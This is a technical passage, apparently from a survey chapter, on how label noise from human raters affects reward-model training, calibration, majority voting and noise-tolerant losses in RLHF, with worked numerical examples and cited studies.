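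Reducing the squared error to 0.001 is the harder part. For a deep network, assuming only that the reward function is smooth, the bound on squared error shrinks like n^(−β/(d+2β)), where n is the number of labels, d the number of input features and β the degree of smoothness. With d = 10 and β = 1, halving this bound takes 2^12, or about 4,000, times as many labels. Halving the published regret bound takes the same increase when α is near 1, but about 17 million times as many labels when α = 1/2. A language model's inputs have far more than ten features, so these rates can't explain why reward models learn from datasets of ordinary size, and the features must have much more structure than the theorem assumes.

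### An experiment on ambiguous labels

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguous labels in simulation. Each prompt was ten random numbers and had two possible outputs, whose reward gap varied between −4 and 4 as a sine function of the prompt. They trained a small network on 16,384 comparisons, with labels from either the Bradley–Terry or the Thurstone model. In between 10% and 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the label probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6. As this share increased, regret on clean test prompts rose and varied more between runs. The pattern was the same for two other reward functions.

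They don't state how they selected the cases. If they did so at random, the replaced labels are coin tosses on average, whatever the gap. When a share m of cases is replaced, the average label probability becomes

p = m/2 + (1 − m) · σ(Δ),

which is the formula for careless slips with ε = m/2. The experiment would then cover uniform noise from 5% to 40% on top of the usual impression errors. It would not vary the noise exponent either, since careless slips leave α unchanged.

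Ambiguity near the decision boundary would have had a much smaller effect than random replacement, which gives even cases with a reward gap of 4 a flip rate of about 50%. With this reward function, roughly 6% of cases already have a Bradley–Terry label probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the experimenters had replaced the 10% of cases closest to the boundary, the flip rate of the most reliable of them would have risen from 35% to between 40% and 60%, or 50% on average. The rest of that 10% would have changed less on average.

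Luo and colleagues infer from the results that developers may need to filter out ambiguous samples. If the selection was random, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that destroying the labels on clear cases is harmful. Filtering real data for ambiguity removes pairs that were close to begin with, and labels on those pairs still help estimate the scores.

### Three assumptions that language models strain

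The theorem assumes that every prompt has the same fixed, finite list of possible outputs. The constant in the regret bound grows with the length of the list, and the proof gives each output its own part of the network. A language model can write too many different hundred-word answers for anyone to list. The assumption fits better when a developer draws a few candidates per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, although the candidates still differ from prompt to prompt.

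More candidates also mean closer runners-up. Suppose true scores follow a standard normal distribution and the learned scores add independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Candidates | Average true gap between the best two | Regret |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Regret grows with the number of candidates, even as the top two get closer, because a larger set offers more to gain from a perfect choice and is more likely to include an output that the reward model overrates. In this example, choosing by the reward model's scores loses about 11% of the gain from perfect scores, however many candidates there are.

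The second assumption, coverage, is that the comparisons link all outputs well enough to place them on one scale. Luo and colleagues give an example with four outputs, one of which appears in a single comparison. The factor in front of their error bound then grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, which cancels the benefit of more labels. Comparing every pair equally often avoids this, as does comparing every output with one common reference. Preference datasets for language models rarely resemble either design, since an answer may appear in only one comparison. The reward model then has to place that answer by its resemblance to others.

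Training moves the language model towards outputs that raters have seldom compared, which makes coverage worse. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies how the location of scoring errors affects the trained model at different distances from the original. Errors among high-reward outputs did little damage while the model stayed close to the original, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away. Errors among low-reward outputs mattered much less.

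Average squared error can hide this problem. Suppose a reward model scores outputs exactly, except for one in a thousand, which it scores 5 when the true score is 0, the average. Its average squared error is only 0.025. If 1,000 candidates have true scores drawn from a standard normal distribution, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is overrated. When one is, the model almost always selects it and loses about 3.2 in true reward, far more than it would lose by confusing two excellent outputs.

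New labels on the trained model's own outputs can restore some coverage. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the gap between the learned reward and the simulated true reward narrowed over repeated rounds of labelling and training. How fast it narrowed depended on whether training included the old comparisons or only the latest batch.

The third assumption is that most prompts have a clear best answer. According to Luo and colleagues, developers can verify this by estimating how often raters prefer one output to another. That requires several labels per pair, which public datasets seldom provide, and the developer must also know which output is best.

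*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports the nearest available figures, based on votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. In 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 votes for one side or the other, each model won between 40% and 60% of those votes. In half of those pairs, one model won more than 82%. The share of pairs in the 40% to 60% range was 14.2% for image generators and 41% on a site for comparing code.

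These percentages are averages over many prompts for each pair of models, so we can infer little from them about individual answers. A 60% winning share could come from close votes of 60 to 40 on every prompt, or from one model being clearly better on 60% of prompts and clearly worse on the rest. Lee also discards ties, which removes some of the closest comparisons, and notes that model pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes.

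### Learning to select from labels with a third flipped

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests how much label noise worsens selection when all the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers treated the scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and simulated labels with a 33.6% flip rate. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. For each new prompt, each smaller model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The researchers measured success by the largest gain in true score over an average answer, across all the numbers of candidates they tried.

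Their theory treats selection as a search for the highest of many normally distributed scores. With M comparisons, the average gain of any method is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2πM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of true scores, K limits how far the selection may depart from the original model's distribution of answers, and π is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. If π is 1 and K is large, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%.

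The limit is the same for error-free and Bradley–Terry labels. The researchers also prove that a suitable dataset achieves gains of this order in both cases, although noise lowers the constant. In their construction, raters compare a fixed set of answers with one another, and each answer's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, flipped labels average out. The remaining mistakes are between answers so close in quality that the expected loss shrinks to zero. Noise would defeat this method only if it flipped labels on clear pairs more often than not.

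The trained models' gains grew with √(log M), as predicted. For the smallest model, a curve of this shape explained 99.2% of the variation in gains with error-free labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the next size up, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, learned only from error-free labels. The researchers suggest that the fit is looser with noisy labels because more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

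The noise may have done harm even though the fit is good, because the percentages describe only a curve's shape, and two curves with the same shape can have different heights. The experiment also didn't test careless slips, shared biases or human raters, since the noise had exactly the form that the log loss assumes.

### Choosing pairs with wider margins

A developer can also reduce the number of close calls when building the dataset. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, a rater picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with a rejected answer, either the worst or one chosen at random from the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry fit learns from such pairs.

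The simplest version to analyse draws the rejected answer afresh, so it can happen to be better than the chosen one. Suppose many answers are possible, each with a small probability, and the better of two answers beats a share F of all answers and the worse beats a share F′. The fitted reward gap between them is then about

(N − 1) · log(F / F′).

For answers at the 90th and 80th percentiles, the margin is 0.12 with N = 2 and 1.77 with N = 16. When both answers appear in one comparison, the better one is the chosen answer 53% of the time with N = 2 and 85% of the time with N = 16. The margin widens, even though the difference in quality stays the same, because a larger N makes it much more likely that the better answer is the winner of its group.

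The analysis assumes the rater never errs, so the reversed pairs come entirely from how the dataset is assembled. Reversed pairs don't occur in the two versions developers use, because the rejected answer comes from the same group as the winner. An unrestricted model could then keep lowering its loss by increasing the gaps between scores. With bounded scores, the fitted gaps approach those of the versions with independent draws as N grows.

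As N grows, almost every comparison comes to involve one of the very best answers, so the dataset contains less information about the order of the rest. On artificial data, a larger N gave better accuracy when there were few comparisons, but from 8,192 comparisons onwards N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 it was up to 10 percent more accurate than N = 8. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. The advantage of N = 16 shrank with more data, but N = 2 never became more accurate.

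Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when human labels are scarce. But finding the best of N answers through pairwise comparisons takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues' estimate of about log₂ N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 groups need 30,720 human judgments, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs. A large N saves labour only if raters can pick out the best of many answers at a glance, as they may with images.

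*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) trained 84 language models directly on preference pairs chosen by reward score, and also found that a wider margin between the two answers helped. Pairing an answer that scored two standard deviations above the average with one that scored two below usually worked best, ahead of the common practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Pairs with a small margin worked poorly, but they never made a model worse than it was before training. These experiments trained language models on a fixed set of pairs, so they don't show that a reward model should ignore close calls when it has to rank good answers.

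### Whether gaps shrink as the model improves

If training makes all of a model's answers better and more alike, raters will find more and more pairs hard to judge. The most direct evidence comes from *Llama 2*. Over 14 weekly batches of comparisons, Meta repeatedly replaced the models that wrote the answers with improved ones. The share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose sharply, while the share they called "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to raters having to choose between two equally good answers. But it also hired more raters and collected more long conversations over the same period, and either change could have made raters less decisive.

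Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separate changes in raters from changes in models by analysing 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that never changed. The share of ties stayed flat, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes was also flat in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. Raters on that site didn't become less able to tell answers apart, which makes Meta's explanation more plausible. The comparison is loose, because Meta paid its raters and asked them for degrees of preference, while Arena's voters are anonymous visitors.

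Category labels are less stable. In the same data, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. Chen and colleagues found a similar rise among votes by the same person, and the rise persisted after they controlled for the prompts. If raters of single outputs behave the same way, their threshold for "acceptable" rises over time. An output just above the old threshold then gets mostly positive labels one year and mostly negative labels the next, with no increase in random error.

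Further evidence that outputs become more alike is indirect. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses, a measure of their variety, fell continuously during training. Responses with less varied wording probably vary less in quality too, but a model can use similar wording for good and bad answers.

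If gaps shrink by half, from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.5, and raters stay as precise as before, the Bradley–Terry flip rate rises from 32.5% to 40%. But the average loss from following a single label falls from 0.19 to 0.14, because mistakes matter less when the gaps are smaller. Each label also becomes less useful. Following one avoids 52% of the average loss from choosing at random when the standard deviation is 1, but only 30% when it is 0.5.

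## What scores and probabilities mean under each kind of noise

The meaning of a reward model's scores and probabilities depends on the noise in the labels. A developer can pick the best of several outputs from their order alone, but other uses depend on the values themselves. A safety filter compares a probability with a cut-off, and reinforcement learning changes a language model more when an output's score is further above average.

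### Calibrated to raters but not to clean labels

Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time. A reward model that predicts 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 if it predicts 0.5 and 0.76 if it predicts 0.9. For any label probability p, the average loss is lowest when the prediction q equals p. Other predictions add

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training on log loss minimizes the average of this divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces the recorded frequencies, training with enough data finds it.

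A reward model can be perfectly calibrated to raters and badly calibrated to clean labels. For example, Bradley–Terry raters choose the better output 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1. A reward model with the true scores gives the better output in these pairs a probability of 0.73, even though it ranks that output higher every time.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.7 for a group of pairs, and raters choose A in 70% of them. If every pair has a label probability of 0.7, A is always the better output. But raters might instead be unanimous for A on 40% of the pairs and almost evenly split on the rest, with a slight majority for B. A is then the better output in only 40% of the pairs. In both cases, the model looks perfectly calibrated against the recorded labels.

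For a reward model's scores to add no systematic bias to reinforcement learning, they have to match the success probability of each individual attempt. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for AI systems that write software, argues that calibrated scores add no such bias, because attempts with a score of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time. But if half of all attempts succeed, a reward model that scores every attempt 0.5 is also calibrated, and training on its scores would teach the system nothing. When scores do match each attempt's success probability, uniform noise that flips 10% of the labels turns a success probability c into a score of 0.1 + 0.8c, so the average training update shrinks by 20% but keeps its direction. Noise that varies between attempts can also change the direction.

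### How noise near the boundary sets the scale

Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the outputs, which can be too little information to choose the best action. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads with equal probability to a loss of 10 or a win of unknown size. Comparisons of the three outcomes show that winning is better than playing safe and that losing is worse, but not whether the win is worth more than 10, which determines whether the risk is worth taking.

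*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap in reward is between the two options. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the gap is 1, and if they choose A 88% of the time, it is 2.

Most of this information comes from comparisons between outputs of similar quality. Raters choose the worse output about once in 8,000 comparisons at a gap of 9 and about once in 60,000 at a gap of 11. Few datasets contain enough comparisons to distinguish these gaps directly, but the gaps can be inferred from a chain of closer pairs. For example, if each of ten outputs beats the next 73% of the time, the first is 9 points better than the last.

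Without label noise, the training loss doesn't determine how large the scores should be. If a reward model orders every pair correctly, doubling its scores lowers the loss on every pair. The loss is 0.31 at a predicted score gap of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling without reaching a minimum. The size of the final scores therefore depends on when the developer stops training, or on any penalty for large scores. The same happens with noisy labels if each pair has only one label and the network is flexible enough to memorize them all.

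Raters' errors set the unit in which a reward model's scores are measured, so a penalty or cut-off tuned for one reward model can be wrong for another that learned from more precise raters.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that raters are equally precise on every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if their attention varies and they lean towards one answer by default, different score gaps can produce the same preference rate. A 73% preference for A could come from a gap of 1 with full attention, or a gap of 2 with half the attention. B could even be better by 1 point if raters lean towards A by 2 points for an unrelated reason. Collecting more labels of the same kind or using a larger network can't distinguish between these explanations.

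A weaker assumption still gives the relative sizes of gaps, but no unit. Suppose the label probability rises with the gap along an unknown curve that is the same for all pairs. If raters choose A over B as often as they choose B over C, the two gaps must be equal. Category labels don't give even relative sizes, because the developer can stretch the scores in any way that preserves their order and adjust the curve to match.

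Under uniform noise on a strict ordering, how often raters prefer one output to another doesn't depend on how much better it is, but a Bradley–Terry fit still produces gaps between the scores. If ε is 0.2 and raters compare three outputs equally often in all pairs, the fit puts adjacent scores 0.97 apart, even if the first two outputs are nearly identical in quality and the third is terrible.

### How uniform noise compresses large gaps

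Now suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model but also reverse 10% of their choices through carelessness. By the two-part formula, the label probability is 0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ). The apparent gap is the one that a developer would infer from this probability without allowing for careless slips, log(p/(1 − p)):

| True gap | Better output chosen, no slips | Better output chosen, 10% slips | Apparent gap |
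|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 2.19 |

The apparent gap can't exceed 2.20, since raters never choose the better output more than 90% of the time. Small gaps shrink by about a fifth, and a gap of 4 shrinks by almost half. Temperature scaling, a common correction, multiplies all scores by one number, so it can't restore small and large gaps at once. Multiplying by 1.95 restores the gap of 4 but turns the gap of 0.5 into 0.78, while multiplying by 1.26 restores the gap of 0.5 but leaves the gap of 4 at 2.58.

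A developer who knows ε can undo the compression by computing (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε) before converting to a gap. If the value used for ε is slightly wrong, the result is reliable only for small gaps. When the true rate of slips is 10%, a gap of 4 comes out as 3.2 if the developer assumes 8%, and as 5.2 if the developer assumes 11%. The same mistakes change a gap of 0.5 only to 0.48 or 0.51.

### When no set of scores fits the labels

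For comparisons, a reward model can't reproduce all the apparent gaps in the table. If A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C, the apparent gaps are 1.42 for each neighbouring pair and 2.05 for A and C. But the gaps between a model's scores must add up, so a model that matches both 1.42 gaps has to put A and C 2.84 apart.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, scores can reproduce the recorded frequencies only if each output can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of choosing one output over another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds for A over C must then equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. Here the product is 17, but the actual odds for A over C are 7.7.

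The fitted scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer collects. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps are about 1.2 for each neighbouring pair and 2.4 between A and C. The reward model then gives the better output a probability of 77% on neighbouring pairs, where raters choose it 80% of the time, and 92% on A and C, where they choose it 89% of the time. If raters compare only neighbours, the model is perfectly calibrated on those pairs but predicts 94% for A over C.

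*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) warns of the same problem when a language model supplies the labels. A judge calibrated to people on one set of comparisons may not be calibrated on the comparisons a developer selects next.

Linear scores can be easier to correct. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove that if the features are normally distributed, a logistic fit still finds the right direction for the weights when raters don't follow the logistic curve, and gets only the scale wrong. If the true gaps follow a standard normal distribution and 10% of labels are careless slips, the fit multiplies every gap by about 0.74. Dividing by 0.74 restores the true gaps, although the resulting probabilities no longer match the recorded labels. If the features have another distribution, the direction can be wrong too.

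Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two ways a preference model can be wrong. The label probability may not follow the assumed curve, as when raters make careless slips, or the reward model may be unable to represent the true scores. They propose training a second, more flexible model to predict raters' choices, and using its predictions on additional pairs of answers to make the main reward model's estimates less variable.

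Their method improves on ordinary training by reducing random variation, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from using the wrong model. With unlimited data, it converges to the same compromise as ordinary training, and their bound on lost reward contains the same term for this error. On the HH-RLHF data, its answers beat those of existing methods in 77–81% of comparisons.

Scores cannot represent some preferences. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any scores will get at least one pair wrong, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out. If the underlying preferences form a strict ordering and flip rates stay below one half, neither careless slips nor noise near the boundary produces such cycles.

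### How majority votes stretch gaps

Developers often collect several labels per case and keep only the majority verdict, which has the opposite effect on scores. If each of five raters independently chooses the better output with probability 62%, the majority chooses it with probability

10 × 0.62³ × 0.38² + 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 + 0.62⁵ = 72%.

The apparent gap rises from 0.49 to 0.93. The reward model may be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities now describe how often a panel of five would choose the output, so they are overconfident as predictions about one rater.

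This table shows the apparent gap after a vote, with and without careless slips by individual raters:

| True gap | Majority of five, no slips | Majority of five, 10% slips each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 9.78 | 4.37 |

Majority voting stretches large score gaps more than small ones, because the majority is wrong only if at least three of the five raters err on the same pair. Careless slips shrink the gaps. If raters slip 10% of the time, the two distortions nearly cancel at a gap of 4, but smaller gaps are still about 50% too large.

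Cheng and colleagues show that a logistic fit to the majority votes of m raters inflates the scale by a factor that grows like √m. For five raters and standard normal gaps, the factor is about 2. As the number of raters grows, the majority verdict approaches the clean label and the scores grow without limit, as they do with error-free comparisons.

Voting also discards information. The majority of m raters is in doubt only if the label probability is within roughly 1/√m of one half, so the verdicts on other pairs provide little information about the weights. With 25 raters per pair, and ignoring constants, using all the labels reduces the variance of the estimated direction by a factor of 25, while using majority votes reduces it by a factor of about 5. Voting discards less information when there are more close calls. With a noise exponent of 1/3 instead of 1/2, voting reduces the variance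 by a factor of about 11.

These comparisons assume that raters follow the logistic curve. Cheng and colleagues find that when raters don't follow it, adding more of them to a fixed set of pairs eventually stops improving a fit to all the labels but keeps improving a fit to majority votes. A developer who doesn't know the right curve and only needs to rank outputs therefore has a reason to use majority votes. Estimating probabilities that describe individual raters requires the separate labels.

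### Thresholds other than one half

Symmetric flips below one half leave the boundary in place, but a safety filter usually requires more than a bare majority. Let η be the share of careful raters who would call an output safe, and suppose the developer wants to release only outputs with η above t. Menon and colleagues show that, if raters then flip their labels with probability ρ, the equivalent cut-off for recorded labels is

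t + ρ(1 − 2t).

The cut-off for t = 0.9 is 0.82 when the flip rate is 0.1 and 0.74 when it is 0.2. The second term is zero at t = 1/2, so the flip rate doesn't matter for an ordinary majority.

If the flip rate varies between equally safe outputs, no single cut-off is right for all of them. A cut-off of 0.82, which is correct for a flip rate of 0.1, passes some substandard outputs that raters judge without flips. It also rejects every output with a flip rate of 0.2, because the recorded approval can't exceed 0.8.

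Boundary-consistent noise is easier to handle. If the flip rate depends only on quality, equally safe outputs have the same flip rate, and recorded approval still rises with η. There is then a single correct cut-off, and to set it the developer needs only the flip rate for outputs at the 90% standard. The average flip rate over all outputs would give the wrong cut-off because it includes the noisier cases near η = 1/2.

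A reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons can correctly identify the safer of two outputs without showing whether either is safe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities before anyone uses them for safety decisions. The developer has to fit this layer to category labels, so its probabilities reflect the flip rates of those labels.

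### Fitting the curve from data

A developer can estimate how the label probability changes with the score instead of assuming the logistic curve. The standard method, isotonic regression, requires only that the curve never decreases. Suppose five outputs, from lowest to highest score, have the labels unacceptable, acceptable, unacceptable, acceptable, acceptable. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, giving probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With thousands of labels, the steps become small and approximate a smooth curve.

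Isotonic regression takes the scores as given. The Isotron, which Menon and colleagues recommend for boundary-consistent noise, learns linear scores and the curve together:

1. Start with all weights at zero and a simple rising curve.
2. For each case, subtract the predicted probability from the recorded label, which counts as 1 or 0. Multiply the difference by the case's features, and add the average over all cases to the weights.
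3. Sort the cases by their new scores and refit the curve by isotonic regression.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

Their proof works because boundary-consistent flips that vary smoothly with the score turn one smooth, rising curve into another. The algorithm can learn the second curve without knowing the first. For the three outputs above, a fitted curve can give 80% at a gap of 2 and 89% at a gap of 4, a combination that no Bradley–Terry scores can produce.

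The fitted curve describes recorded labels, so it doesn't reveal how many of them are wrong. If u is the probability that a careful rater gives a positive label and ū is the recorded probability at the same score, the flip rate is

(ū − u) / (1 − 2u).

Suppose 80% of recorded labels are positive, and let u be the share of careful raters who would give a positive label. If u is 88%, the flip rate is about 10%. If u is 100%, the flip rate is 20%. The developer therefore has to know u to find the flip rate, and can't find it even then if u is one half.

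Fitting the curve also takes many labels where it is nearly flat. With 10% careless slips, raters choose the better output 88.6% of the time at a gap of 4, and close to 90% when the gap is very large. Telling these two rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 labels on pairs with a gap of 4. And since isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, it can't correct a reward model that ranks long answers too high.

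### How well calibrated reward models are

Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins, compare the average predicted probability with the observed frequency in each bin, and average the differences, giving fuller bins more weight.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration error of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model must pick the correct one of four responses. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer entirely wrong.

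The formula in the researchers' appendix calculates each response's probability by dividing its score by the sum of the four scores. A Bradley–Terry model requires e^score in place of each score. If the researchers applied the formula as printed to the models' raw scores, their results don't measure the calibration of Bradley–Terry probabilities.

The benchmark also compares predictions with designated correct answers, not with how often raters choose each answer. A model that learned rater noise perfectly would look underconfident on it, because it would assign 73% probability to a preference that the benchmark always counts as correct. Adjusting the scores to lower the benchmark error would make the model overconfident about what raters will choose.

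*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, consistently overestimated the chance of success, particularly when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero. A weaker model is less likely to finish correctly from the same partial solution, so a score that doesn't depend on which model is writing can't be calibrated for every model.

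Calibration error averaged over all pairs can hide larger errors on clear cases. In the example where careless slips multiply every gap by 0.74, the average calibration error against recorded labels is only about half a percentage point. But at a true gap of 3, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the better output 90% of the time, and they choose it 86% of the time. At a true gap of 4, it predicts 95%, and they choose it 89% of the time. Splitting the results by predicted gap would show these errors.

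*WildReward* measures how accurate the reward model is on pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold, and how many pairs remain as the threshold rises. It suggests combining the reward model with stronger language models or human experts. To turn score differences into probabilities, it fits a logistic curve with an adjustable slope and offset on half of the benchmark and tests it on the other half. Such a curve always approaches 100% for large gaps, so it can't represent raters who make careless mistakes on clear cases.

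*InfAlign* (2024) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that an answer's score should equal its rank among answers to the same prompt. The researchers used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts. On most prompts the scores differed from the ranks, and the size of the difference varied between prompts. The same score can therefore mark an excellent answer to one prompt and an ordinary answer to another. Bradley–Terry scores measure gaps between answers, not ranks, so this mismatch is not evidence of miscalibration in the usual sense.

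In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and compare the share that score response A above response B with the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer A, seven out of ten models should score it higher. In their experiments, these groups of models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function.

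If 70% of people prefer one response in a pair and 30% prefer the other, a single reward function treated as choosing the higher-scoring response every time has a squared error of at least 0.09 on that pair. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 70% would have no error on it. But a language model trained to maximize the Bradley–Terry model's score would still favour the majority's response, and the 30% who prefer the other one would rarely see it.

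## Noise-tolerant losses when the noise lies near the boundary

Careless labels on clear pairs incur a large log loss, so a few of them can distort the fit. Researchers have proposed several loss functions that limit this distortion. Most of the supporting proofs assume uniform noise, and some of their conclusions fail when the flip rate depends on the pair.

### Why symmetric losses tolerate uniform noise

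Let s be the reward model's predicted gap for a pair, and let ℓ(s, y) be the loss when the label is y. A symmetric loss satisfies

ℓ(s, A) + ℓ(s, B) = C for every s,

where C is a constant. The simplest example is zero-one loss, which is 0 when the predicted sign matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. Its sudden jump makes it hard to minimize, so researchers often use a smooth version called sigmoid loss, which is σ(−s) for label A and σ(s) for label B. Both have C = 1. Log loss is not symmetric, because its two values add up to 1.4 at a predicted gap of zero and 4.0 at a predicted gap of 4.

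Suppose the clean label is y and the rater flips it with probability ρ. The expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − ρ) · ℓ(s, y) + ρ · (C − ℓ(s, y)) = (1 − 2ρ) · ℓ(s, y) + ρC.

Under uniform noise ρ is ε for every pair, so averaging over all pairs gives

loss on recorded labels = (1 − 2ε) · loss on clean labels + εC.

With ε = 0.2 and C = 1, a reward model with a clean loss of 0.10 has a recorded loss of 0.26, and one with a clean loss of 0.15 has a recorded loss of 0.29. The noise shrinks the difference but can't change which model has the lower loss. This holds for any set of reward models, however limited.

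Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, proved this kind of tolerance for zero-one loss. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, extended it to every symmetric loss, including sigmoid loss. They also point out that the standard convex losses, which are easier to minimize, are not symmetric.

An invented example shows how log loss can fail. Suppose 60% of outputs are 10 points above a quality threshold, 30% are 5 points above it and 10% are 5 points below it. The reward model already measures quality correctly, and training adjusts only the position of the threshold. With clean labels, log loss and sigmoid loss both place the threshold about 0.6 points too low, which still classifies every output correctly. If raters flip 20% of labels at random, sigmoid loss does not move the threshold. Log loss moves it to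 5.1 points above the true position, so the model wrongly rejects 30% of outputs. This happens because a fifth of the best outputs now carry an "unacceptable" label, and log loss fits those labels by lowering every score.

If the raters in this example followed the Bradley–Terry model instead, log loss would put the threshold in the right place, because the model can produce the true label probabilities. Log loss also finds the right boundary under uniform noise if the model is flexible enough to fit each group of outputs separately. Symmetric losses therefore have the largest advantage when the model is limited and the noise is uniform.

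### When the flip rate varies

If each pair has its own flip rate, the same calculation gives

loss on recorded labels = average of (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (clean loss on x) + a constant.

Each pair now has a weight of 1 − 2ρ(x). For Bradley–Terry raters, the weights are:

| Size of reward gap | Flip rate | Weight |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
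| 4 | 1.8% | 0.96 |

A pair with a gap of 0.1 counts about a nineteenth as much as a pair with a gap of 4, so pairs with small gaps contribute little to the training objective.

The weights don't change the optimum if the reward model can assign any score to each pair. Training can then minimize each pair's loss separately, and multiplying that loss by a positive number doesn't change where it is lowest. Menon and colleagues use this argument to prove that symmetric losses have the same optimum on clean and recorded labels whenever flip rates are below one half.

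A real reward model is limited, so getting one pair right can mean getting another wrong, and the weights then decide which pair matters more. Take the two classifiers compared earlier, now as reward models A and B. Model A errs on 10% of pairs, all with a flip rate of 0.45. Model B errs on 3%, all with a flip rate of 0.05. With zero-one loss, their excess errors are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|:---|---:|---:|
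| Sign error | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| Excess error with the varying flip rates | 0.100 × 0.1 = 0.010 | 0.030 × 0.9 = 0.027 |
| Excess error with uniform noise of 0.2 | 0.100 × 0.6 = 0.060 | 0.030 × 0.6 = 0.018 |

A developer who trains or selects on recorded labels gets model B under uniform noise and model A under the varying rates. Model A would still have come out ahead if it had been wrong on up to 27% of pairs, as long as those pairs all had a flip rate of 0.45. More labels would only make the preference for model A more certain.

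Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the assumption that some model in the class makes no mistakes on clean labels. Such a model has a zero-one loss of zero on every pair, so it is the best choice whatever the weights are. For sigmoid loss, which never reaches zero, they also require the curve to be steep enough. Neither assumption helps a developer whose best available model still gets some pairs wrong.

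Model A is the better choice if each mistake is weighted by the reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a flip rate of 0.45 corresponds to a gap of 0.2 and a flip rate of 0.05 to a gap of 2.9. The average loss per pair is then 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 points for model A and 0.03 × 2.9 = 0.09 points for model B. Model A is also the better choice if the developer wants the model to agree with as many raters as possible.

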